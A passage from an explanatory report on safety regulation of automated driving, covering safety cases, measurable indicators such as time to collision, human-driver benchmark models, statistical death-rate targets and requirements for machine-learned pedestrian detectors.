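The fourth claim is the weakest because it depends so much on what the imagined driver would do. The manufacturer may say that a careful person would pass the van at 15 km/h. An assessor may reply that near a lecture hall, between classes, such a person would slow to 10 km/h and could then stop in 2.2 m. The regulation has no formula to settle the disagreement. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) found a similar gap in a draft of the EU rules, which required vehicles to anticipate danger but did not explicitly require assessors to check this.

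One weak claim can make a safety case fail, so the assessor has to check each claim individually. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), a paper on automated driving, recommends working from the bottom up, judging how well the evidence supports each claim before judging the whole case.

### How UL 4600 compares

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, also centres on a safety case. It has no benchmark such as the careful driver and no pass/fail driving test. The manufacturer decides what level of risk is acceptable and has to justify that decision.

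Its main contribution is a very long list of topics that the safety case should consider, from sensor faults to the behaviour of passengers. The list grades the topics by how firmly they apply. A manufacturer must address the mandatory ones but may omit a highly recommended one if it records a good reason. The list makes it less likely that a hazard will be missed because nobody thought of it, and it gives assessors a starting point. The shuttle's assessor, for example, could use it to ask about pedestrians with unusual outlines.

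UL 4600 and the UN texts can be used together. A manufacturer could use the UL list to prepare the safety case that Regulation No. 185 requires, although a UL assessment would not replace the official approval. The University of York, which publishes its own method for writing safety cases for autonomous systems, likewise recommends UL's work as complementary guidance.

### The objection that a safety case leaves too much to judgement

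In January 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, published its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which opened docket NHTSA-2026-0034 for public comments on the draft GTR. A consumer group and the carmakers both replied that the draft lacked objective criteria, but each was worried about a different party's discretion.

Consumer Reports accepted the careful driver as a general concept but wanted criteria against which NHTSA could check a vehicle. It warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if manufacturers certified their own vehicles, and asked for an independent assessment by the agency or outside experts. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 adults, about 79% at least somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would, which suggests that the public would like fixed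 tests too. The survey is evidence of what people find reassuring, which may differ from what makes vehicles safer.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation was more concerned about the assessor's discretion. Manufacturers must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft does not specify how many scenarios are enough, so an authority could always ask for more. The draft also gives no deadline for the review and no way to appeal. The Alliance also objected to the flat rule against causing collisions, arguing that physics makes some collisions unavoidable. It still supported adopting the GTR.

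Discretion matters even more under Regulation No. 185, because one lenient authority could let a system with a poorly argued safety case into every country bound to accept its approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when Switzerland asked about the regulation's competence requirements for authorities, Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The receiving countries therefore depend heavily on that authority's skill.

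The worry that safety cases become paper exercises is justified. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

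The best argument against fixed limits is that adequate numbers do not exist yet. The Alliance itself quoted NHTSA's admission that the agency lacks the data, methods and metrics for performance standards on automated driving. A regulator that insisted on fixed limits would have to wait for the research or guess. Fixed limits also involve judgement, since a committee has to choose the 4 m and the 15 km/h. With a safety case, the manufacturer at least has to write down its reasons, so an assessor or a court can challenge them later. And as Consumer Reports acknowledged, combining a management system with a safety case helps keep safety claims valid as the software changes, which a single test before sale cannot do.

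The UN texts also provide for an audit, an independent review, confirmatory tests and reporting from service, but these checks on the safety case only partly answer the objection. The Alliance observed that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications the reviewer needs. If a country allowed an internal review and skipped the confirmatory tests, a vehicle could reach the road with little check on the manufacturer's own opinion of its safety.

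The two groups disagree most about review before sale. The Alliance regards it as type approval under another name, for which NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff. It would rather have the agency audit documents and concentrate on vehicles already in use. NHTSA has since announced, in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, new guidance to replace advice from 2017. The outline in GlobalAutoRegs includes possible chapters on the safety case and the management system. Voluntary guidance can improve the documents companies write, but it will not require anyone outside the company to read them.

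Drafters can narrow the discretion without giving up the safety case. For the shuttle, they could require evidence from wet roads and from a minimum range of pedestrians, bar anyone who worked on the design from reviewing the case, and set a deadline for the assessor's decision. They could also add a fixed stopping test as a minimum requirement. In a related request, Consumer Reports asked that a safety case never excuse a vehicle from the existing federal standards. The UN drafters may also tighten the two texts. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety-case evidence and audits of management systems among the work items they considered in October 2026 for the next amendments.

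## Turning a safety goal into measurable indicators

Nobody can measure directly whether an automated driving system drives as safely as a competent and careful person. To write a requirement that a laboratory can check, drafters must choose a situation, something to measure in it, a limit, a measuring method and an allowance for error. The 2026 UN texts leave most of these choices to the manufacturer, but *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on motorway lane-keeping, fixes several. One of its most detailed rules concerns the cut-in, in which a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the automated car.

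| Step | What the drafters decide | The cut-in rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the system must achieve | No collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable |
| Situation | When the limit applies | A slower car enters at constant speed, after moving sideways in view for at least 0.72 seconds |
| Indicator | What to measure | Time to collision when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking |
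| Threshold | Where a pass becomes a fail | Speed difference in m/s, divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds |
| Measuring method | How to get the value | Track tests with a real car or a soft dummy car, at speeds and gaps the authority chooses |
| Tolerance | How much error to accept | The test report must describe the set-up well enough for others to repeat it |

The threshold is based on braking distance. A car braking steadily at 6 m/s² needs *v*²/12 metres to lose a speed difference of *v* m/s, which corresponds to a time to collision of *v*/12 seconds. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m.

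If the gap is larger than that, the automated car must avoid the collision. If it is smaller, a collision does not by itself break the rule, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy. The threshold applies only under the conditions in the "situation" row, so it does not cover a driver who swerves across in half a second or one who brakes while moving over.

Small measurement errors can change whether a vehicle passes the test. Suppose a laboratory plans a cut-in exactly at the limit, with a gap of 4.5 m and a speed difference of 20 km/h. If the true values are 4.3 m and 21 km/h, the time to collision is 0.74 seconds and a crash would not count as a failure. If they are 4.7 m and 19 km/h, the time is 0.89 seconds and a crash would count. Drafters should therefore state the permitted error for each quantity.

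The recording equipment must also be precise enough for the indicator. The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the vehicle to log events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, with a time stamp accurate to within one second. That is accurate enough for counting events, but not for checking a limit of 0.81 seconds.

### The main indicators and their formulas

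| Indicator | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Gap ÷ closing speed | 10 m at a closing speed of 20 km/h gives 1.8 s |
| Following gap | Own speed × time gap | 60 km/h and 1.6 s give 26.7 m |
| Deceleration | Loss of speed ÷ time | From 60 km/h to a stop in 4 s is 4.2 m/s² |
| Jerk | Change in deceleration ÷ time | From 0 to 6 m/s² in 0.5 s is 12 m/s³ |
| Event rate | Number of events ÷ exposure | 3 emergency stops in 1,500 hours is 2 per 1,000 hours |

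Time to collision can be calculated only while the gap between vehicles is closing. Two cars travelling 3 m apart at exactly 60 km/h have no time to collision, yet the rear car would almost certainly crash if the front car braked hard. A rule for following another vehicle therefore also needs a minimum gap.

Regulation No. 157 requires cars and vans to keep a time gap that rises with speed, from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Buses and heavier lorries must leave 2.4 seconds, or 40 m, at 60 km/h. Above that speed, national traffic rules apply. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the regulation lets the system restore it at the next opportunity without harsh braking. Without this exception, the automated car would have to brake hard each time a vehicle merged in front of it, which could cause a crash behind it.

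Deceleration helps distinguish ordinary driving from an emergency. The regulation treats a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the crash.

Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, matters most to the people on board. A standing passenger can brace against steady braking but may fall if it begins suddenly. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the Commission sets general limits of 2.4 m/s² on horizontal acceleration and 5 m/s³ on jerk, though an emergency may justify more. The acceleration limit applies to braking and cornering combined. Because the two accelerations are at right angles, their combined value is the square root of the sum of their squares. A shuttle that brakes at 2.0 m/s² while cornering at 1.5 m/s² reaches 2.5 m/s² and exceeds the limit, although each value alone is below it.

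An event rate depends on what counts as an event and on the unit of exposure. To count hard stops, for example, drafters must first define the deceleration at which a stop counts as hard. The unit of exposure can also change how two vehicles compare. If a shuttle that averages 20 km/h and a coach that averages 80 km/h both have one death per 10 million hours, the shuttle has 5 deaths per billion kilometres and the coach has 1.25.

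### A simulated driver as the benchmark

Annex 3 of Regulation No. 157 offers two computer models of a competent and careful driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the automated car should avoid it too. The models cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and cut-outs, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle.

"Performance model 1" is a reaction-time model. For a cut-in, timing starts when the centre of the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander by about that much. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². A cut-in counts as dangerous only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

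If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car enters at 40 km/h, the gap closes at 5.56 m/s until the brakes take effect.

| Phase | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Build-up to full braking | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

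With *v* for the speed difference, *T* for the first three durations added together, *b* for full deceleration and *j* for the build-up time, the formula is:

gap = *vT* − *bj*²/6 + (*v* − *bj*/2)²/2*b*

The result is 9.97 m, which corresponds to a time to collision of 1.8 seconds. If the gap is at least that large when timing starts, the model classifies the crash as preventable. About two-thirds of the distance is used up before the brakes take effect.

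This 10 m is compatible with the 4.5 m in the cut-in rule because the two gaps are measured at different moments. The model uses the gap when the other car starts to stray, and the rule uses the gap when that car's tyre is already over the line. With lanes 3.5 m wide and cars 1.8 m wide, the other car moves about 0.78 m further sideways between these two points. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the gap shrinks from 10 m to 5.7 m in that time. The rule is therefore somewhat stricter than the model in this example, because it requires the automated car to cope with a gap of 4.5 m. A drafter who copied a threshold from one text into another without specifying when the gap is measured could more than halve the required gap, or double it.

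### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the fuzzy safety model

The reaction-time model simulates a driver who does nothing until the danger is clear and then brakes fully, whereas careful drivers often ease off earlier. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared four models in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, partly to see how much this anticipation matters. Two were already in the regulation, and the other two were their own fuzzy safety model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an industry proposal.

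Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driving technology, published RSS in 2017. It defines a safe distance for the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds:

*d* = *v*₁*t* + *at*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/2*b*₁ − *v*₂²/2*b*₂

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind, *t* its response time, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time and *b*₁ the least braking it will then apply. The front car's speed is *v*₂ and its hardest braking is *b*₂. In the 60 and 40 km/h example, with a response time of 0.75 seconds, no acceleration, and braking of 4 and 7 m/s², the safe distance is 38.4 m. RSS also has a safe sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. As Mattas and colleagues point out, the response is still all or nothing, so the driver need not react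 at 39 m but must brake at 38 m.

The fuzzy safety model replaces this switch with a gradual response. Fuzzy logic lets a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" be partly true, with a score between 0 and 1. The model, which became "performance model 2" in the regulation, works in three steps:

1. **Sideways check.** The model divides the sideways distance between the cars by the other car's sideways speed. There is a possible risk if this time is shorter than the automated car would need to pass the other one completely, plus 0.1 seconds.
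2. **Lengthwise check.** The model calculates two scores. The proactive score rises when the gap would be too short if the other car braked hard. The critical score rises when a crash is close even if the other car keeps its speed.
3. **Reaction.** The proactive score alone produces braking of up to 4 m/s², which the model treats as comfortable. The critical score adds up to 2 m/s² more. Braking starts 0.75 seconds after the model detects the risk.

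For the proactive score, the model calculates a safe distance in much the same way as RSS, using comfortable braking and a 2 m margin. It also calculates an unsafe distance, using maximum braking. The score rises from 0 to 1 between them. With the automated car at a steady 60 km/h and the other at 40 km/h, the regulation's values give these responses:

| Gap | Proactive score | Critical score | Braking |
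|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 0 | 0 | None |
| 35 m | 0.55 | 0 | 2.2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1 | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |
| 7.4 m | 1 | 0.49 | 5.0 m/s² |
| 6 m | 1 | 1 | 6.0 m/s² |

Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of crashes that count as unpreventable. A model that can prevent more crashes sets a higher standard for the automated car. The team checked the four models against real traffic data and judged the fuzzy model the most suitable, and the UN added it to the regulation because of these results. However, the team had also designed the fuzzy model, and the data came from drone footage of ordinary motorway traffic, which included few emergencies.

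The sideways check can also raise an alarm too easily. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long, are centred in neighbouring 3.5 m lanes, 1.7 m apart sideways and 10 m apart lengthwise. If the slower car drifts over at 0.5 m/s, it would close the sideways gap in 3.4 seconds. The automated car would also need 3.4 seconds to get past, so the check's extra 0.1 seconds makes the result a possible risk. The drift may only be a driver wandering within the lane.

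### How the models did in real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman found no earlier study that had tested the regulation's models on real crashes or near-crashes, so they ran one in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025). They used 38 cut-ins in which the driver braked and narrowly avoided a crash, taken from an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads for up to three years. They excluded drivers who were distracted or steered away, because the models represent attentive drivers who only brake.

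The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video. They then removed the real driver's braking, kept the car at constant speed and let each model take over in a simulation. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| Result | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
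| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The reaction-time model collided with the other car when that car moved sideways quickly. The model times its reaction only from the other car's position and uses fixed delays, so it allows the same time for a violent swerve as for a gentle drift. Real drivers react to the urgency of the movement. They braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the events, compared with 35% for the model.

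The fuzzy model had the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the reaction-time model was neither competent nor careful and that the fuzzy model might be too careful.

Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and all were driving in the United States. More importantly, every event was one in which the human had avoided a crash, so the study cannot show that people crash less often than the model. But if a crash is unpreventable under a benchmark and an ordinary driver prevented it, the benchmark is wrong about that case. The study found three such cases in 24 events, which is enough to show that the reaction-time model can be too lenient. It is not enough to show how often, because three collisions out of 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere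 from about 3% to 32%.

An authority that used the reaction-time model could therefore excuse an automated car for a crash that most attentive drivers would have avoided. If it used the fuzzy model, it might fail a car for a crash that nobody could have prevented, or encourage manufacturers to build cars that brake whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts slightly.

The regulation does not explain where the reaction-time values came from. Some of the background is in the *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver. 3.0* (2022), a guide from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association. The clearest account of a public benchmark therefore comes from the industry it applies to. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the time until the other car crosses sideways into the path. They also recommend checking any benchmark against crashes and near-crashes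 as well as everyday driving.

The European Commission's research centre has since tested a different use of the fuzzy model: sorting preventable cases by difficulty. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran a campaign of cut-in tests and reported that the tests were feasible and the sorting effective. This is useful because laboratories can run only a few tests and need some of them to be hard. It does not answer the criticism of the model as a benchmark, however, because a model can rank cut-ins correctly by difficulty and still draw the line between preventable and unpreventable in the wrong place.

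### Death rates and the hours needed to prove them

Because tests cover only a few situations, some rules add a statistical target for all the driving a fleet does. The Commission's 2022 rules define unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Each manufacturer must set its own acceptance criteria, taking accident data into account where they exist. A footnote to point 7.1.1 of Annex II suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on European accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

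The figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. The figure is still in the rules, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended them in March 2026, left Annex II unchanged.

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 20 hours a day would drive 7.3 million hours a year. At the target rate, it would kill about three people every four years.

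Showing that the fleet meets the target takes about as long. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the manufacturer needs a result that would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were *r* or higher:

*T* = ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

The fleet would need about 4.1 years without a death. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours, or 6.5 years.

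A good system could easily fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Making zero deaths a condition of approval would therefore reject about a quarter of systems that are ten times safer than required.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. The manufacturer will probably replace the software many times over four years, so data from the early hours will reveal little about the current version. Evidence is even harder to gather before sale, because a few test cars cannot drive 30 million hours. The public-road test in Regulation No. 157 lasts about 15 hours. It can reveal clumsy merging or missed speed limits, but it provides no evidence about death rates.

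Manufacturers therefore also count events that happen more often. If the target were one injury crash per 100,000 hours, the same formula would require 300,000 hours without such a crash, which the fleet would complete in 15 days. Near-misses and hard stops are more frequent still, so their rates can be measured sooner. However, an automated car may have fewer minor bumps than a human driver but an unusual weakness at high speed, so a low rate of minor events is reassuring only if there is evidence that it goes with a low rate of serious ones, including fatal crashes.

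An overall rate can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. With a shuttle service, for example, fewer passengers and more cyclists might die without changing the total. The Commission's rules partly cover this by forbidding a system to put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those outside. To measure such a shift, drafters would need separate rates for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, and each would take even longer to establish.

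### How drafters refine indicators

A single threshold often turns out to cover two different situations. The Commission's rule for cut-ins has the same structure as the one in Regulation No. 157, but its threshold depends on whether any passengers are standing or unbelted. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, a vehicle whose passengers are all belted must avoid the crash if the time to collision is above 0.71 seconds. With standing or unbelted passengers, the threshold rises to 1.32 seconds, because the rule assumes that a bus with standing passengers can brake at only 2.4 m/s², while other vehicles can reach 6 m/s².

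If a pedestrian or cyclist cuts in, the rule assumes the bus brakes at 6 m/s², even when passengers are standing. The drafters accepted some risk of falls on the bus to protect someone outside it who could be killed. A single average threshold would have hidden this choice.

Drafters can also tighten a threshold as the technology improves. Regulation No. 157 allows a 0.35-second delay before full braking, while the Commission's 2022 formula allows 0.25 seconds for vehicles with belted passengers. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, this reduces the shortest cut-in gap that the vehicle must handle from 4.5 m to 4.0 m. The Commission also requires vehicles to meet its cut-in limits in all environmental conditions. Since no car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice, a manufacturer must make the vehicle react earlier, drive more slowly or stay off icy roads.

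Drafters sometimes replace a formula that no longer suits the situation, as the March 2026 amendment did for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The car must avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, and this duty replaces the cut-in formula. An absolute duty is more realistic here because the speed limit is 30 km/h and the manufacturer must set a lower maximum where the car park requires it. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs 7.9 m to stop from 30 km/h but only 0.5 m from 5 km/h. A manufacturer can therefore meet the duty in most cases, at least, by making the car drive very slowly past blind corners.

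These changes need evidence, which a standard can help to produce. The Commission lets manufacturers depart from the listed scenario parameters if they document their own measures and assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. Regulation No. 157 allowed only cars and vans to start ordinary lane changes, but under a footnote, the UN working party was to reconsider that restriction before September 2024.

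Drafters also have reason to review thresholds when the scope widens. JAMA's 2022 guide extended its scenarios from motorways to ordinary roads, and the association published a further edition, *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, in March 2026. Reaction times that suit a motorway may not suit a street where children play between parked cars. When drafters change a threshold, they should recalculate old test results with the new one, because otherwise a tighter limit can look like a decline in safety.

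### How indicators fail

Manufacturers may design to score well on an indicator rather than to meet the safety goal behind it. If a standard measured only collisions in cut-in tests, a car that braked hard at any movement nearby would get a perfect score but be dangerous on the road. Regulation No. 157 therefore includes a test in which the car must not brake at more than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The authority also chooses the test values and must include difficult cases, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test.

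A company can also manipulate event rates, for example by adding thousands of hours of driving on empty roads at night to lower its rate of hard stops. Separate rates for busy and quiet roads would reveal this.

An indicator can also depend too much on the product it tests. In the valet parking rules, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in several tests. The rules define this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. On a literal reading, a system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could pass those tests with a larger dummy. The approval authority can demand additional tests, and the duty to avoid all collisions still applies, but a fixed minimum size would be safer.

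False precision is harder to notice because exact numbers look scientific. The reaction-time model gives full braking as 0.774 g. In the 60 and 40 km/h example, rounding this to 0.75 g lengthens the required gap by only 7 cm, but the gap grows by 1.1 m if the driver takes 0.2 seconds longer to perceive the risk. The model therefore gives three decimal places for the value that matters least, while using single fixed values for reaction times, which vary a great deal between people. It also assumes ideal grip. If the car could brake at only 0.5 g on a wet surface, the required gap would be 11.1 m.

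A range of values would describe human drivers more accurately than a single number. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, proposes to start from what society expects of a good driver, express each expectation mathematically and rank the expectations by importance. It then looks for the range of values that corresponds to competent human drivers. A standard still needs one number to separate a pass from a fail, but drafters who have seen the range can explain why they chose a value at the cautious end or in the middle.

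The death-rate target has a similar weakness because it combines data on cars, lorries, buses and coaches, whose speeds and death rates differ widely. A campus shuttle that never exceeds 25 km/h could meet 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and still be more dangerous than the human-driven minibus it replaced. The footnote limits the figure to comparable services and situations, so the shuttle's manufacturer should compare it with slow minibuses on similar routes, even if sparse data make the resulting target less exact.

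## Writing requirements for components that learn from data

Time to collision and death rates describe how a whole vehicle drives, but drafters may also want requirements for one part, such as the neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. Developers train such a network on labelled examples, adjusting its numerical weights until its answers match the labels. ISO 26262 and other older functional-safety standards instead assume that engineers write software from a specification, in code that a reviewer can read.

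*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers prefer machine learning for perception because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. A reviewer can trace an ordinary requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, but no particular group of weights corresponds to "detect children". The network can also miss someone while the hardware and code all work as designed, so engineers looking for faults find nothing to repair. Retraining can change all the weights at once, so a developer who adds pictures of scooters to fix one weakness may create another.

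ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault. One of its examples, which *PCICF* (2025) cites, is a skateboarder whom a detector ignores because the pedestrians in its training data moved more slowly. However, the standard's acceptance criteria apply to the whole vehicle, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes, so someone still has to determine what they require of a single detector. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026).

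The older standards still suit the parts of a vehicle that do not learn from data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) recommends first deciding which parts ISO 26262 can cover as written. For example, ordinary code that resizes camera images stays under ISO 26262, even if its output goes to a neural network.

### Clauses that work for a trained model

| Subject | Possible clause for a pedestrian detector | What it can miss |
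|---|---|---|
| Input domain | The detector works in daylight and light rain, at up to 70 km/h | Conditions nobody listed |
| Dataset coverage | The images include all listed distances, poses and kinds of clothing | Rare combinations |
| Labelling | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large | People the labeller overlooked |
| Performance by group and condition | The miss limit applies separately to children, wheelchair users and rain | Weaknesses within a group |
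| Robustness | The limit holds until visibility falls to 100 m | Differences between real and artificial fog |
| Run-time monitoring | The system flags images unlike its training data | Familiar-looking images that the network still gets wrong |
| Fallback | After a flag, the vehicle slows until it can stop within the distance it can see | Errors that raise no flag |
| Updates | After retraining, the developer repeats every test, and no group's result may worsen by more than a stated margin | Tuning to a test set that the developer uses repeatedly |

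Clauses on data coverage can easily require more data than anyone can collect. For a stop-sign detector, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, asked for samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. The categories produce 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 classes of sign, but the dataset had only about 52,000 images. Even if a third of the cases could never occur, there would be only about one image per case. A drafter could instead require samples of every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with glare, plus a list of combinations that experts consider dangerous. Hawkins took a similar approach for the final test data, adding combinations that people or earlier automated vehicles find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

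Average scores can hide failures that affect safety. Hawkins combined missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score, mean average precision, and required at least 0.90. *LFA* (2026) warns that such a score can mask individual missed objects because it averages within each class. Separate limits for missed objects and false detections are easier to link to a hazard.

Robustness limits need to be stated in units that can be measured on the road. Hawkins's chosen model maintained its score at image-editing haze settings up to 0.5. The drafter would have to convert that setting into visibility in metres before anyone could use it to restrict the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

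The labels also determine what counts as an error. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* describes a detection in one frame of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, that was counted as wrong but might have matched a real object nobody had labelled. Drafters who need general rules for data can cite the ISO/IEC series on data quality for machine learning listed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which includes parts on measures, management and governance.

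### A pedestrian detector from hazard to miss rate

SMIRK is an openly published emergency-braking system for a simulated car on rural roads. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out its requirements from the hazard down to the data:

| Level | SMIRK's requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian |
| Vehicle | The car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
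| Detector | It recognises the pedestrian whenever the radar measures a time to collision below 4 seconds |
| Miss rate | It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, counted image by image |
| Sequences | In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 m at most once |
| Dataset | The images cover distances from 10 to 100 m, all viewing angles of an upright person, and speeds up to 15 km/h |

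The 80 m follows from the 4 seconds, since a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 m in that time. The dataset was harder to get right. The developers simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, or 4,928 in all. The fastest figures move at 4 m/s (14.4 km/h), slightly below the requirement. The developers also required fair representation by gender and age, but the simulator's only children were boys and its only road workers were men. Even thousands of scenarios provide little evidence about pedestrians who differ from these eight figures.

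The step from the hazard to the 7% miss rate is the weakest. The developers adapted their limits from earlier publications and checked that SMIRK worked with them. They did not calculate how many pedestrians a car with that miss rate would hit.

Salay and colleagues show how to make that calculation for a laser-based detector that must see a stopped car ahead. The vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second.

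1. Simulation showed that a break of 0.48 seconds in braking could cause a crash. That is five frames.
2. The tracking software remembers a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.
3. An approach lasts at most 55 frames.
4. In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. Allowing for sampling error, the team used 6.7%.
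5. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000.

The measured miss rate was lower in crowded scenes, at 4.5%, but the team had only 67 such frames and therefore had to assume 11%. This raised the calculated chance of a dangerous sequence to about 1 in 500. Crowded scenes made up roughly 4% of the data but contributed almost 90% of the calculated risk. If the team had found the same 4.5% in 1,479 crowded frames, the chance would have fallen below 1 in 300,000. The calculation therefore supports a quantitative requirement that the dataset include enough crowded scenes for sampling error to no longer dominate the result.

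### Why successive misses are not independent

A car that travels at 70 km/h and takes ten images a second moves less than 2 m between images. The pedestrian, the coat and the light stay almost the same, so whatever caused the network's error in one image is probably still there in the next.

If SMIRK's car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 31.5 m to stop from 70 km/h. The car captures about 24 images of a stationary pedestrian between the radar's warning and the last moment to brake. If each image had an independent 7% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the person in all 24 would be less than 1 in 10²⁷. But if the detector had the same miss rate because it never recognised 7% of pedestrians, the car would hit one pedestrian in 14.

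Experiments support counting consecutive missed detections. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases did not reduce them. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more than the rate. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which a detector missed a car ahead for 38 frames, though a gentle lane change would have been enough to avoid the car. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in all later frames too.

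SMIRK's five-image rule catches scattered misses well. A detector whose misses were independent would need a miss rate of at most about 3.3% to pass. But a detector that missed 1% of pedestrians in every image they appeared in, and always detected the rest, would satisfy both the five-image rule and the 7% limit.

A better clause would require the detector to find at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in each listed group, early enough for the vehicle to stop. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test the detector on about 3,000 different people per group without a failure. If the clause allowed only 1 failure in 10,000, the test would need about 30,000 people per group.

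Because such evidence is expensive, drafters may also require monitoring while the vehicle drives. SMIRK has a monitor that rejects images unlike its training data, to prevent the car from braking for things that are not pedestrians. The developers assumed a driver who could brake for a missed pedestrian but could do nothing about a sudden false stop. On a driverless shuttle, the same monitor could cancel braking for a person in an unusual costume, so an unfamiliar image should make the shuttle slow down instead.

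Objects that a detector misses are hard to monitor for because the planning software receives no sign that anything is wrong. *TRIM* (2026) proposes watching the detector's internal activity over several frames for patterns associated with misses. A drafter who requires such a monitor should also set limits on how often it overlooks a miss or raises a false alarm.

### What the current texts require

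| Text | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Performance limits and foreseeable misuse in road vehicles | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024, with a revision planned |
| ISO 8800-1 and 8800-2 | Concepts and general requirements for AI in road vehicles | Registered as projects on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in all industries | Published in January 2024 |
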